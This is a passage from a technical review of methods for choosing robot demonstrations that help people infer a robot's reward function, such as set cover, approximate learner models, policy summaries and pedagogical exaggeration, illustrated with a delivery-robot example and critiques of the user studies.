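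The target is the policy's class because any weights in it lead to behaviour as good as the robot's own, except weights that score every state the same. The algorithm also has a finite list to cover, so it can stop once it has covered every item.

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single action in a single state. They trained an IRL program on the chosen demonstrations, then checked its policy against the true reward.

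| How the demonstrations were chosen | Average number | Loss in reward | Wrong actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By volume, with ten million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| By set cover | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 s |
| By set cover, keeping redundant constraints | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 s |
| At random | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 s |

The volume method took almost three hours and stopped after half as many demonstrations as the learner needed, so its high error rate comes partly from showing too little. Random choice is a fairer test of how well set cover selects demonstrations, because the two methods used about the same number. Random choice led to wrong actions in 10% of states, compared with 0.7% for set cover, but the total loss in reward was small, so most of those mistakes must have lost little reward. Removing redundant constraints cut the number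 of demonstrations by about three quarters with almost no effect on accuracy.

The speed advantage matters most when there are many features. In a second experiment, which avoided the problem of ties, the volume method still chose too few demonstrations when there were ten or more features. The delivery robot has only three features, few enough that it is practical to measure the remaining area directly, as Lee and colleagues do.

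Greedy selection doesn't always find the smallest possible set. Brown and Niekum claim the same 1 − 1/e guarantee for their algorithm, but that guarantee applies to how much a fixed number of greedy choices can cover. The number of choices needed to cover everything can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints. Finding the minimum is probably impractical on large problems. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard for a related learner that copies actions using a linear rule. This means no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in every case, and the paper also uses an approximation.

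### A learner who draws every valid inference

All of this assumes that the learner compares the robot's route with every relevant alternative, turns each comparison into an exact constraint, and remembers and combines all the constraints. Brown and Niekum show that three common IRL algorithms meet this assumption when the demonstrations contain no errors, but people may not.

The two demonstrations that the set-cover algorithm chose for the delivery robot show how much a viewer has to infer. Neither includes a band of mud with a four-step detour, yet the algorithm counts the robot's behaviour there as taught. To predict that behaviour, a viewer has to notice that the robot crossed mud to recharge, so the penalty for mud is no larger than the reward for recharging. They must then recall from the other demonstration that the robot would not take four extra steps to recharge, and conclude that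 the penalty for mud is at most the penalty for four steps.

In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lee, Admoni and Simmons tested such demonstrations on people. The set-cover algorithm chose two of the 25,600 demonstrations in their version of the delivery task. Those two give an ideal learner as much information about the weights as the other 25,598 combined. The study had three tasks and 54 participants, in three groups of 18 that each saw the same number of demonstrations. Participants who saw the algorithm's choices predicted the best route in 61% of tests, compared with 65% for those who saw moderately informative demonstrations and 67% for those who saw the least informative ones. The differences were not statistically significant, and a study this small could have missed a modest benefit. Participants also tended to rate demonstrations as less informative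 when they scored higher on the algorithm's measure.

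## Allow for the way people infer from examples

Lee's participants gained nothing measurable from the two demonstrations that would have taught an ideal learner the most. One remedy is to choose demonstrations for a less capable learner that makes some of the mistakes people make. Huang and colleagues tried this four years earlier in their driving study, which compared five such learner models with the ideal one.

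### Learners who overlook small differences

Their teaching algorithm assumes that a passenger starts with a probability for each set of weights the car might have and updates it after every trajectory by Bayes' rule:

P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(ξ₁ | w) × … × P(ξₙ | w)

P(w) is the passenger's initial belief in the weights w. P(ξ | w) is how likely the passenger would find trajectory ξ if the car had those weights. The algorithm looks for the traffic situations that give the true weights the highest final probability. Since it can't check infinitely many weights, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 candidates at random and gave each the same initial probability. The modeled passenger remembers every demonstration, and because the terms multiply, the order of the demonstrations doesn't affect the passenger's final belief.

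P(ξ | w) contains every assumption about how people judge a trajectory. For the ideal learner of the previous section, it is 1 if ξ is optimal under w, and 0 otherwise. A single demonstration can therefore permanently rule out a candidate w under which the trajectory is only slightly worse than optimal, a difference people may not notice.

Huang and colleagues relaxed the rule in two ways, using a distance d between the demonstrated trajectory and the best trajectory under w:

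- *Elimination*: P(ξ | w) is 1 if d is no larger than a tolerance τ, and 0 otherwise. The learner still eliminates candidates, but only when the mismatch is large enough to notice.
- *Reweighting*: P(ξ | w) is proportional to e^(−λd). The learner never fully eliminates a candidate, but believes in it less the larger the mismatch. A larger λ makes each mismatch count for more.

Suppose a viewer of the delivery robot considers only three possibilities, that crossing mud is as bad as one, three or five steps. They watch the robot take a two-step detour around one patch, then cross the band rather than take four extra steps. If mud were as bad as one step, the detour would score one point less than going straight through. If it were as bad as five, crossing the band would score one point less than going round. Measuring distance by these shortfalls gives the following beliefs after both demonstrations:

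| Learner | One step | Three steps (true) | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Elimination, τ = 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Reweighting, λ = 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |

The exact learner has finished learning, but the elimination learner has learned nothing because neither shortfall exceeds its tolerance. To teach the elimination learner, the robot needs demonstrations that fall further short under the wrong candidates. If the robot took an eight-step detour to avoid three crossings, the learner would eliminate the one-step candidate, under which the detour falls five points short. If the robot crossed all three patches when the detour was ten steps, the learner would eliminate the five-step candidate, under which crossing also falls five points short.

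### Three ways to measure the mismatch

The distance in the example is based on reward, which suits people who have trouble comparing the total rewards of two trajectories. Huang and colleagues also tried two measures based on how the trajectories look.

*Euclidean distance* averages the gap between the positions on the two trajectories at each moment. It models people who can't tell similar-looking trajectories apart. The delivery robot's detour around one patch stays within a cell of the direct route, so such a viewer might learn little from it, even if the direct route would have been much worse.

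*Strategy distance* groups trajectories into types, such as merging ahead of another car and merging behind it. The distance is zero within a type and infinite between types. This learner notices only whether the car ends up ahead of or behind the other car, not how closely it passes.

Elimination and reweighting are equivalent for the distance that can only be zero or infinite, so the two rules and three distances give five different models. The exact learner is elimination by reward with a tolerance of zero. Reweighting by reward is mathematically the same as maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that assumes the demonstrator makes random errors. In this model, the demonstrator is perfect but the viewer's judgement is noisy.

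Each model also needs a value for τ or λ. Huang and colleagues tried powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ rather than estimating the value from people's answers. They kept the value that led the algorithm to choose the largest number of distinct examples, provided the examples after the first raised the probability of the true weights by at least 0.1. They reasoned that people are teachable but need more than one or two examples.

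### Choosing one demonstration at a time

The algorithm picks demonstrations greedily, each time adding the situation that most raises the probability of the true weights. It stops after ten examples or when no further example helps.

For the elimination learner with equal initial probabilities, this greedy procedure eliminates at least 63% as many candidates as the best possible choice of the same number of demonstrations, as with Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm. All remaining candidates are equally likely, so the demonstration that most raises the probability of the true weights is the one that eliminates the most other candidates. The 63% bound holds because a demonstration rules out the same candidates whenever it appears, so it can't eliminate more remaining candidates late in the lesson than it would have early on.

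However, that total is the number of candidates eliminated, and the learner's final belief can be much further from optimal. Suppose the best possible lesson eliminates all 999 wrong candidates and leaves the learner certain. A lesson that eliminates 63% of them leaves 368 candidates, including the true one, which then has a probability of less than 0.3%. Greedy selection may do far better in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to. Huang and colleagues don't claim even this 63% guarantee for the reweighting learners.

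### The driving experiment

The study used 21,216 simulated highway situations, each with three lanes, the self-driving car and one other car. They varied in the other car's position and speed, and in whether the self-driving car had to merge right or drive on. In two thirds of them (14,144), the self-driving car could reach its goal without interacting with the other car. The remaining 7,072 comprised 3,536 merging situations, plus 1,768 where the other car was ahead and 1,768 where it was behind.

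The reward depended on five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, deviation from the initial speed, turning, and distance from the goal. With the true weights, the car was not especially cautious about other vehicles.

The algorithm chose only one demonstration for the exact learner, because in that situation each of the 999 wrong candidates would have led to a trajectory at least slightly different from the true one, and the learner could eliminate them all at once. This could hardly happen on the delivery grid, where many different weights give the same route. A car's path is continuous, so a small change in the weights can shift it by an amount that a computer can detect but that is too small for a passenger to notice.

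Huang and colleagues first tested the lessons on simulated learners. Each learner did best with the lesson designed for it. The exact learner could identify the weights from any of the lessons, including one made of random situations, while the approximate learners learned very little from the random lesson. Lessons designed for Euclidean distance worked reasonably well across the different learners, which made them a reasonable choice for people, since nobody knew how people would learn from the lessons.

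They then recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw the lesson designed for one of the six learners, then took the six-question test described earlier, with its signed confidence score.

Participants scored highest after the lesson for the elimination learner with Euclidean distance, significantly higher than those who saw the exact learner's single example (p = .025). Lessons for most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact learner's, despite showing more demonstrations. Across the lessons, the number of demonstrations had almost no correlation with scores (r = 0.03), so length alone probably doesn't explain the best lesson's advantage.

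The p-value makes the result look stronger than it is. Huang and colleagues picked the best of five models by its average score, then compared that model with the exact one using the same participants. A model can come first partly because its participants happened to be good at the task, and a test on the same people includes that luck in the result. Multiplying the p-value by five, a simple if conservative correction, gives 0.125. Testing the chosen model on a new group of participants would have been better than any correction.

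The evidence for choosing among the approximate models is weaker still. The choice of distance had a marginal effect (p = .07), with Euclidean distance best and reward distance worst, and the choice between elimination and reweighting had no detectable effect. People may confuse trajectories that look alike more readily than trajectories with similar total rewards, but this experiment provides little evidence for this.

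### Demonstrations chosen at random

A passenger who simply rides in the car also sees demonstrations, so a designed lesson should beat a random one. Huang and colleagues recruited another 33 people, of whom 28 passed the attention check, and showed them eight random situations, as many as the longest designed lesson contained. To avoid an unusually good or bad draw, they generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how much they would teach the exact learner, and took the middle one. (This ranking may not have separated the sequences well, since the exact learner could identify the weights even from the one they chose.)

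The best approximate model scored higher than the random lesson, but the difference was not significant (p = .23). The exact learner's single example appeared to do worse than the random lesson.

### Seeing only one of two strategies

Huang and colleagues looked for an explanation and noticed that participants did well on questions about strategies they had seen and badly on questions about the opposite strategy. Participants who had seen the car merge ahead of another vehicle, but never behind one, did worse on a question where it merged behind than participants who had seen neither kind of merge. The first group seemed to conclude that the car always merges ahead. Similarly, someone who saw the delivery robot go round one patch might expect it to go round the long band too.

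To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted the "helpful" demonstrations for each test question, meaning those that showed the strategy in the correct answer. If there were none, the count was minus the number that showed the opposite strategy. This count correlated strongly with confidence scores (r = 0.83), which was the clearest pattern in the study. However, the correlation is between group averages, which usually line up more neatly than individual answers do, and the researchers derived the measure from the same data.

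Huang and colleagues therefore added *coverage* to the algorithm, so that the lesson includes at least one example of each strategy. The new objective is

P(w\* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + ν × (number of strategies shown)

where w\* is the true weights. The factor ν is 0 while further examples still raise the first term noticeably, then switches to 1. The algorithm teaches the weights first and then fills in the missing strategies, still choosing the most informative example of each.

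In a follow-up study, 63 people saw one of two lessons, and 53 remained after the attention check. One lesson added coverage to the best approximate model. The other showed a random example of each of the eight strategies (two strategies for each of the four classes of situation). Huang and colleagues compared the participants' scores with those of the earlier groups.

| Lesson | Compared with the random lesson |
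|---|---|
| Best approximate model | p = .23 |
| Random examples with coverage | p = .159 |
| Best approximate model with coverage | p = .049 |

Only the combination beat the random lesson significantly, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Correcting for even two would put the p-value above the usual threshold of .05. They interpreted the table as showing that both coverage and the learner model contribute, but they didn't report a test comparing the two lessons with coverage directly. One p-value just under .05 and another at .159 don't show that the two lessons differ.

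They also report a marginal overall effect of coverage, with a p-value of .07. But the printed F statistic, 1.82 with 1 and 107 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about .18. The reported p-value would be right if 1.82 were a t statistic, so this may be a labelling error.

Coverage is still worth including in most lessons, because it adds at most one demonstration per strategy and guards against an easy mistake. Deciding what counts as a strategy is harder. The two demonstrations chosen by set cover for the delivery robot show it going round mud, ignoring a recharge station, crossing mud and recharging, so they cover all four of those strategies. But the robot crosses the mud to recharge, and a viewer may conclude that it enters mud only for a reward on the other side. If crossing mud to avoid a long detour is a separate strategy, the lesson needs a third demonstration, which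 would probably correct that viewer's mistake.

### What the journal version added

An ideal learner wouldn't need an example of each strategy, but people benefit from seeing one, which suggests that they do something besides inferring weights. They may copy what they saw in a similar situation. They may also decide which strategy the car will use before considering the exact path, or infer a more complicated reward that changes from one kind of situation to another.

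In the 2019 journal version, Huang and colleagues proposed a stronger learner model and analysed what happens when the learner model is wrong. Huang's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (2019), gives the details.

The new model combines reward inference with copying. It gives each possible trajectory in a new situation two scores. The first is how likely the trajectory is given the viewer's beliefs about the weights, and the second is how closely it resembles demonstrations of the same strategy in the same class of situation. The prediction uses the lower score, so a viewer expects a trajectory only if both scores support it. This reproduces the mistake with the band of mud. A viewer who has seen only detours may have beliefs about the weights that allow for crossing, but the second score for crossing is zero because no demonstration showed it.

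Huang compared the models' predictions with the average confidence that each group of participants gave to each trajectory. The correlations were between 0.34 and 0.40 for the five approximate models and 0.40 for copying alone. Combining copying with each approximate model gave correlations between 0.40 and 0.61, so the best combination accounts for a little over a third of the variation in these averages. Huang tested the combined model on the same answers that had led to it and ran no new teaching study, so it is not yet clear whether lessons designed with it would teach people better.

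The analysis of wrong learner models used simulations. In one, the learner ignored either acceleration or turning, while the teacher assumed it considered all five features. Teaching became much less effective. In half of the chosen situations, the car's trajectory was no longer the best one under the weights the learner was supposed to reach, so an exact learner would eliminate the right answer. Huang suggests that real participants may have overlooked acceleration, which is hard to judge from a video, though easy to feel in a moving car.

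In the opposite case, the learner considered a feature that didn't affect the car's reward, and teaching worked as well as before. But Huang counted the learner as successful if they got the trade-offs between the shared features right, whatever they believed about the extra one. A passenger who wrongly thinks the car avoids turns could pass this test and still mispredict its route.

Errors in the teacher's values for τ and λ, which set how readily a learner rejects candidates, also mattered. When a learner was half as ready to reject candidates as the teacher assumed, the probability of the true weights stayed close to zero after every lesson. Learners who were twice as ready as assumed generally did well with the lessons designed for reward or Euclidean distance. A designer who is unsure how quickly people draw conclusions is therefore safer assuming that they are slow.

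### Inferring the reward or copying the behaviour

In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tested copying more directly. They designed some lessons for an IRL learner and others for an *imitation learner*, which predicts that the agent will do what it did in similar states.

Brown and Niekum's set-cover algorithm chose a fixed number of examples for the IRL learner. Another algorithm chose examples for the imitation learner by repeatedly adding the one that left the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere. In simulations on a grid, a small version of Pac-Man and a simulator of HIV treatment, learners generally predicted the agent best after a lesson designed for their own way of learning.

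Lage and colleagues then gave 147 people one of the lessons for either the grid or the HIV simulator and asked each person to predict the agent's action in nine new states. On the grid, the agent moved between coloured tiles with different rewards. In the HIV task, participants saw bar graphs of six disguised blood measurements and chose between four combinations of two drugs. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

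| Task and lesson | Simulated imitation learner | Simulated IRL learner | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, lesson for imitation | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV, lesson for IRL | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid, lesson for imitation | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid, lesson for IRL | 11% | 100% | 37% |

In the HIV task, where guessing would give 25% accuracy, people did significantly better with the lesson designed for imitation. When explaining their predictions, 78% reported some form of copying, such as looking for the most similar blood levels, and only one person described anything like inferring a goal. This makes sense because people can't use a reward function without knowing what each action leads to, and participants had little idea what the drugs would do.

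On the grid, where guessing would give 20%, the lessons made no significant difference. About 27% of participants described inferring what the agent wanted ("I chose the simplest path to get to a blue square") and 15% described copying. The other descriptions were too vague to classify. Participants who described inferring a goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described copying, but they did no better with the lesson designed for IRL. Only 31 people gave a description clear enough for this comparison, and more capable participants may have been more likely to think in terms of goals.

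The format could also have affected the HIV result. The imitation lesson showed separate states, while the IRL lesson showed short sequences, and people may have found separate states easier to compare with the test questions. Lage and colleagues also picked lessons and test states on which the simulated learners differed sharply, so the choice of lesson may matter less in ordinary cases.

People also used features that neither learner model included. Some people matched the overall shape of the bar graphs. On the grid, some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only tile colour affected its choices. A learner model can therefore be wrong about which features people use as well as how they reason.

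The delivery robot is much more like the grid than the HIV task, since anyone can see where a move will take it. Its viewers can probably infer a reward, so the lesson should give them the close comparisons they need to do so. But some will copy the examples instead, so the lesson should also include examples that look like the situations they will face at work. For a robot whose actions have effects people can't foresee, the second kind of example matters more.

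### Selecting important moments

Other methods show moments when the agent's decision matters a great deal, without modelling the viewer's inference. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats these selections as a form of *policy summary*, a small sample of behaviour that helps people understand the whole policy.

The best-known example comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. For each action a in a state s, the agent has a Q-value, Q(s, a), the total reward it expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The importance of the state is the gap between the best and worst actions:

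I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps a short list of the most important states so far. When it finds a more important state, that state replaces the least important one on the list. It also saves the steps before and after each state, so the viewer sees the state in context. In the study, it condensed 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man into five clips of 40 steps each.

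Important states often resemble each other, so Amir and Amir also made a version that compares each new state with the most similar one already on the list and keeps the more important of the two. A distinctive clip can then stay on the list even if it is less important than others. This serves a similar purpose to coverage but doesn't need a list of strategies.

Participants watched summaries of Pac-Man agents with different levels of skill and chose one to play for them. They picked the better agent significantly more often after these summaries than after random clips or the first clips of a game, and the version with more varied clips improved their choices further. Researchers still compare new methods with this one, as *From Actions to Words* (2025) does in its user study.

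Choosing the better player differs from predicting what a player will do, and importance is a poor guide to what a clip reveals about the reward. The table shows this for the delivery robot at the start of a three-step route, counting only its four moves and assuming it can step in any direction. As before, crossing mud once is as bad as taking r steps.

| Map | Importance of the first move | What the robot's route shows about mud |
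|---|---|---|
| Empty | −3 − (−5) = 2 | Nothing |
| One patch of mud on the direct route | −5 − (−7) = 2 | r ≥ 2 |
| One patch of mud beside the start, off the route | −3 − (−8) = 5 | r ≥ −2 |

On the third map, stepping sideways into the mud would be the robot's worst mistake, so the state scores highest on importance. But the robot has no reason to go there, and avoiding the mud shows only that crossing it doesn't earn a bonus worth more than two steps. The second map is far more informative but scores no higher than an empty one. Importance depends on how bad the worst action is, but a viewer learns about the weights from an alternative nearly as good as the robot's choice.

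*I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents that behave alike in the most important states can produce similar summaries, even if one is much better overall. For example, two delivery robots with mud penalties of 3 and 5 would both avoid the mud on the third map, so that clip wouldn't show that only one of them crosses the band.

*Critical states* are a similar idea, from *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018). As Huang explains in the thesis, many policies choose actions partly at random, and in most states the choice makes little difference. In a critical state, the policy strongly prefers one action or a few. In Huang's example, a robot on a grid can move only up or right, and at one square a wrong move would cut it off from the better of two goals. To avoid showing the same kind of moment repeatedly, the method groups states that the policy's neural network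 represents similarly, then shows the most critical state from each group. Viewers are told that the policy treats only these states and similar ones as critical, which implies that it has no strong preference elsewhere.

These methods suit a person who has to decide whether to use a robot or when to take control from it. A safety driver can watch how the car handles moments when a mistake would be serious, and may spot one that the car should have treated as critical but didn't. The methods also work for a policy that isn't optimal for any known reward. Teaching the reward requires behaviour that follows consistent trade-offs, but it helps people predict what the robot will do when those trade-offs come up in a new place. Lage and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. For the delivery robot, this could mean teaching the weights with close comparisons, then adding a few clips of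 situations where a wrong prediction would do the most harm.

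## Decide whether the robot should act optimally or exaggerate

In the reward lessons described so far, the robot acts optimally and the designer chooses the situation. The designer can instead keep the situation and change the robot's behaviour to make the reward easier to infer. People do this when they teach. *Showing versus Doing* gives the example of a cook who makes sure a beginner sees them wash their hands after touching raw chicken. Similarly, a delivery robot could go far out of its way to avoid a patch of mud. Exaggerating like this is tempting when the designer can't choose the situation, for example because the robot works in only one building.

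### Exaggerating a goal and exaggerating a trade-off

Roboticists already use exaggeration to convey goals. *Legible* motion makes a robot's goal clear to someone who doesn't know it, while *predictable* motion is what someone who knows the goal would expect. Suppose the delivery robot is heading for the right-hand of two neighbouring doors. The straight path is the most predictable, but for the first few metres it could lead to either door. Swinging out to the right makes the path less predictable but more legible. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) confirmed in experiments that the two properties can conflict.

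*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) describes a limit on how far the robot can depart from the expected path. Novice observers found the robot's goal significantly easier to infer when its motion stayed within that limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

A reward trade-off is harder to exaggerate than a goal. A robot heading for the right-hand door can swing out wide without changing its goal. But people infer how bad mud is from the number of extra steps the robot takes to avoid it, so a longer detour conveys a different trade-off.

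### A model of showing

The model in *Showing versus Doing* starts with a demonstrator who is simply *doing* the task, and who usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. An observer who assumes this can use Bayes' rule to infer the weights w from a trajectory ξ. A demonstrator who is *showing* the task anticipates that inference and favours trajectories that lead the observer to the right answer:

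P(showing ξ | w) ∝ P(observer infers w | ξ)^α

If α is 0, the demonstrator chooses a trajectory at random. As α grows, they choose the most informative one more often. The same reasoning applies to teaching someone what "even numbers" means. The examples 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are equally likely if a teacher draws even numbers at random, but only the second set rules out the idea that the phrase means "the number 2".

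This formula doesn't penalise a demonstration for losing task reward. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) corrects this with a demonstrator who maximises task reward plus a bonus for raising the observer's belief in the true reward function.

The 2016 paper tested the model on people in two experiments. In the first, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while others earned one if a partner watching them could then find it. For two of the goals, the model predicts that people who are showing a partner the goal will approach it from the side that best rules out the others. They did so in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. The people showing the goal also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the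 model didn't predict.

The second experiment had 58 participants. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gave eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, and reaching the yellow tile earned points and ended the round. Every participant knew which colours were safe. Those showing the task visited a greater variety of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and returned to tiles already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others.

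Both groups won about the same number of points. Steps had no penalty in this task, so a loop over safe tiles took time but lost no points. The demonstrators were mostly choosing the more informative of several equally good paths. The delivery robot can do this too when two routes tie, but it loses a point for every extra step.

### Whether learners did better

The 2016 paper gave the recorded paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which recovered the true reward more accurately from showing than from doing. This result left open whether people would benefit too.

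Ho, Littman and colleagues then showed the same 464 recordings to new participants, who each watched one and judged which colours were safe. They told half of the observers that the demonstrator knew about them and was trying to show them the safe colours. The design called for 1,856 people, with two observers for each recording in each group.

Observers judged more accurately when they watched recordings of people showing the task. Their odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high, enough to raise someone from 75% correct to about 82%. Knowing that the demonstration was a lesson also helped, but raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14.

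This is good evidence that people learn more from showing than from doing, at least when the demonstrator is a person and observers only have to judge whether something is bad. The observers didn't have to judge *how* bad a colour was, which someone needs to know to predict what the delivery robot will do.

### Why the best performer may not be the best teacher

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that a demonstrator who maximises reward in isolation isn't always the best teacher. In the paper's setting, a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is.

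In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. It assumes the person makes whatever is worth most at that moment. If it sees two staples, it concludes θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

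Now suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth very slightly more:

| The person makes | Worth | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The expert would make two staples, but by making one of each instead, the person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from what the robot does next. By the same calculation, making one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The robot's belief about θ ends up slightly wrong, but it leads to the best behaviour available to the robot.

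Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid. In the expert demonstration, the robot went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there, while in the instructive one it also visited the other good area. Across 500 random reward functions with three features and another 500 with ten, the learner had lower regret after instructive demonstrations.

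The main limitation of these results for the delivery robot is that the demonstrator couldn't choose the situation. The person in the paperclip game can't pick a workshop where the optimal choice is also the informative one, but a designer with thousands of maps to choose from can usually find a map where it is.

### Changing the map so that the robot turns

Li, Scalise and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Critical Points in Trajectories*, changed the map so that a robot's optimal path would reveal its preferences more clearly. To make the robot turn, they put terrain it disliked in its way. They left non-optimal paths to future work.

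They showed 90 people 16 maps of a park with grass and rock. After each one, participants drew the path they expected the robot to take on a new map. The score was the cost of the best path divided by the cost of the drawn path, so a perfect answer scored 1. The table gives average scores for the six maps where the robot preferred one terrain:

| Turns in the path | No steps on disliked terrain | Four steps on disliked terrain |
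|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The first two turns helped a lot. Two more helped only when the robot also crossed terrain that its reward function penalized. Those crossings lowered people's scores but raised their confidence, which is another reason not to use it to judge whether they understand.

These scores are weak evidence against showing the delivery robot cross the band of mud, because there is a way around the mud. Li and colleagues could force a crossing by running a strip of rock from the top of the map to the bottom. Every route then crosses rock, so the crossing doesn't show how bad rock is, and people may have taken it to mean that rock didn't matter.

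On the other ten maps, the robot had no preference, and turns made people's predictions worse. People scored 0.99 when the robot went straight over an even mix of terrain, but only 0.83 to 0.86 when it made four turns and spent most of its path on one kind of terrain. People apparently look for a reason when a robot turns, so a robot that adds unnecessary turns for emphasis is likely to make them infer preferences it doesn't have.

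### A wide detour around one patch of mud

Suppose the delivery robot could avoid a patch of mud with two extra steps but takes four to make it obvious that its reward function penalizes mud. A viewer who overlooks the shorter detour will conclude that crossing mud is at least as bad as four extra steps, when it is only as bad as three. They may then expect the robot to go around the long band of mud, which it crosses.

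A viewer who notices the shorter detour can see that no reward function that penalises steps makes the wide one optimal. An exact learner would therefore have to reject every candidate reward function, including the true one.

A viewer who allows for mistakes can still make sense of the wide detour. Suppose they know that mud has a penalty of 3, and think a step might have a penalty of 0.5, 1 or 1.5. Mud is then as bad as six, three or two steps. They consider three routes (straight through, the short detour and the wide detour) and assume the robot chooses each with a probability proportional to e raised to its total reward. This is the *literal* reading, in which the robot is just doing its job. In the *pedagogical* reading, the viewer assumes that the robot chose its route using the showing formula, with α = 1. If the three candidates start out equally likely, the viewer ends up with these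 beliefs:

| Route and reading | Two steps | Three steps (true) | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short detour, literal | 27% | 37% | 37% |
| Short detour, pedagogical | 29% | 40% | 31% |
| Wide detour, literal | 7% | 25% | 68% |
| Wide detour, pedagogical | 8% | 29% | 63% |

A literal viewer who sees the wide detour concludes that the robot gives steps little weight, and so that mud is probably as bad as six steps. Knowing that the detour is a lesson helps the viewer only slightly. Under the showing formula, a robot with the true weights would choose the short detour more often than either of the other routes, so the wide detour still suggests a heavier penalty for mud than the true one.

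A viewer who knows that the robot exaggerates its detours could ignore the added steps and learn only what the short detour would have shown. A designer who wants a dramatic example would do better to use the map where the robot takes eight extra steps to avoid three crossings, because that detour is just as striking and is also optimal.

### When to announce that it is a lesson

If the robot exaggerates, it should say so, because people will otherwise take its behaviour literally. But the announcement has to be true, and it has to stop applying when the lesson ends. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows why with an example in which a robot watches a person to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching will choose the grass to show that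 it's allowed. An observer who wrongly expects a lesson and sees someone on the pavement will therefore be too quick to conclude that grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan prove that, when the demonstrator and the observer share the same payoff, reading a lesson literally works at least as well as reading ordinary behaviour as a lesson. A teacher who adapts to a literal observer does at least as well with that observer as a demonstrator who isn't teaching. If the demonstrator isn't teaching, the literal reading is by definition the best one. The proof assumes that the observer makes the best possible inference under their reading, which people may not do.

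Milli and Dragan also tested the literal and pedagogical readings on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment, with algorithms as observers. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal algorithm did slightly better than the pedagogical one, though not significantly. They suggest that people vary in how much they teach. Even if a designer makes a robot teach consistently, viewers may interpret its demonstrations differently.

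When the robot acts optimally on chosen maps, the announcement should say that this is its normal behaviour and that the designer chose the maps. Viewers may then also draw conclusions from what the lesson leaves out. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) compares demonstrations to a friend's remark that they ate "some" of the pizza, which implies that some is left. Similarly, if viewers know that someone picked the examples, and none shows the robot crossing mud, they may conclude that it never does. This makes it more important to show every strategy.

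An announcement can also raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. In the experiment with the 464 recordings, it raised observers' confidence by about 3.6 points out of 100, compared with 3.3 for watching someone who was showing the task, but it improved their accuracy much less than the showing did.

Some people will see the robot without being told that it is exaggerating. A co-worker who walks past during someone else's lesson may mistake an exaggerated detour for the robot's normal behaviour, so exaggeration is safer in a simulation than on the warehouse floor.

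## Choose the order and difficulty of the demonstrations

Even if the robot acts optimally in every demonstration, the designer must still choose how many to show and in what order. For an ideal learner, the set-cover algorithm selects only two demonstrations of the delivery robot. In one, the robot takes a long detour around three patches of mud and ignores a recharge station along the way. In the other, it crosses mud to recharge.

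A person may learn little from the same pair. To learn from the long detour, they have to count the patches and the extra steps, divide one number by the other, and separately work out why the robot passed the station. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons proposed that more informative demonstrations take more effort to interpret. They measured both information and effort by the size of the behaviour equivalence class, the set of weights that the demonstration leaves possible, so a demonstration with a smaller class should be harder to interpret.

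This would explain why the set-cover demonstrations gave people no advantage in their first study. Lee and his co-authors also suspected that two or three demonstrations per task were too few. People can benefit from an example that repeats a point, even if an ideal learner wouldn't need it.

### Building up to the informative examples

Their remedy was *scaffolding*, a term from education research for support that helps a learner do something they can't yet do alone. Here it means starting with demonstrations that reveal little and working up to those that reveal the most. The algorithm builds the lesson from the end:

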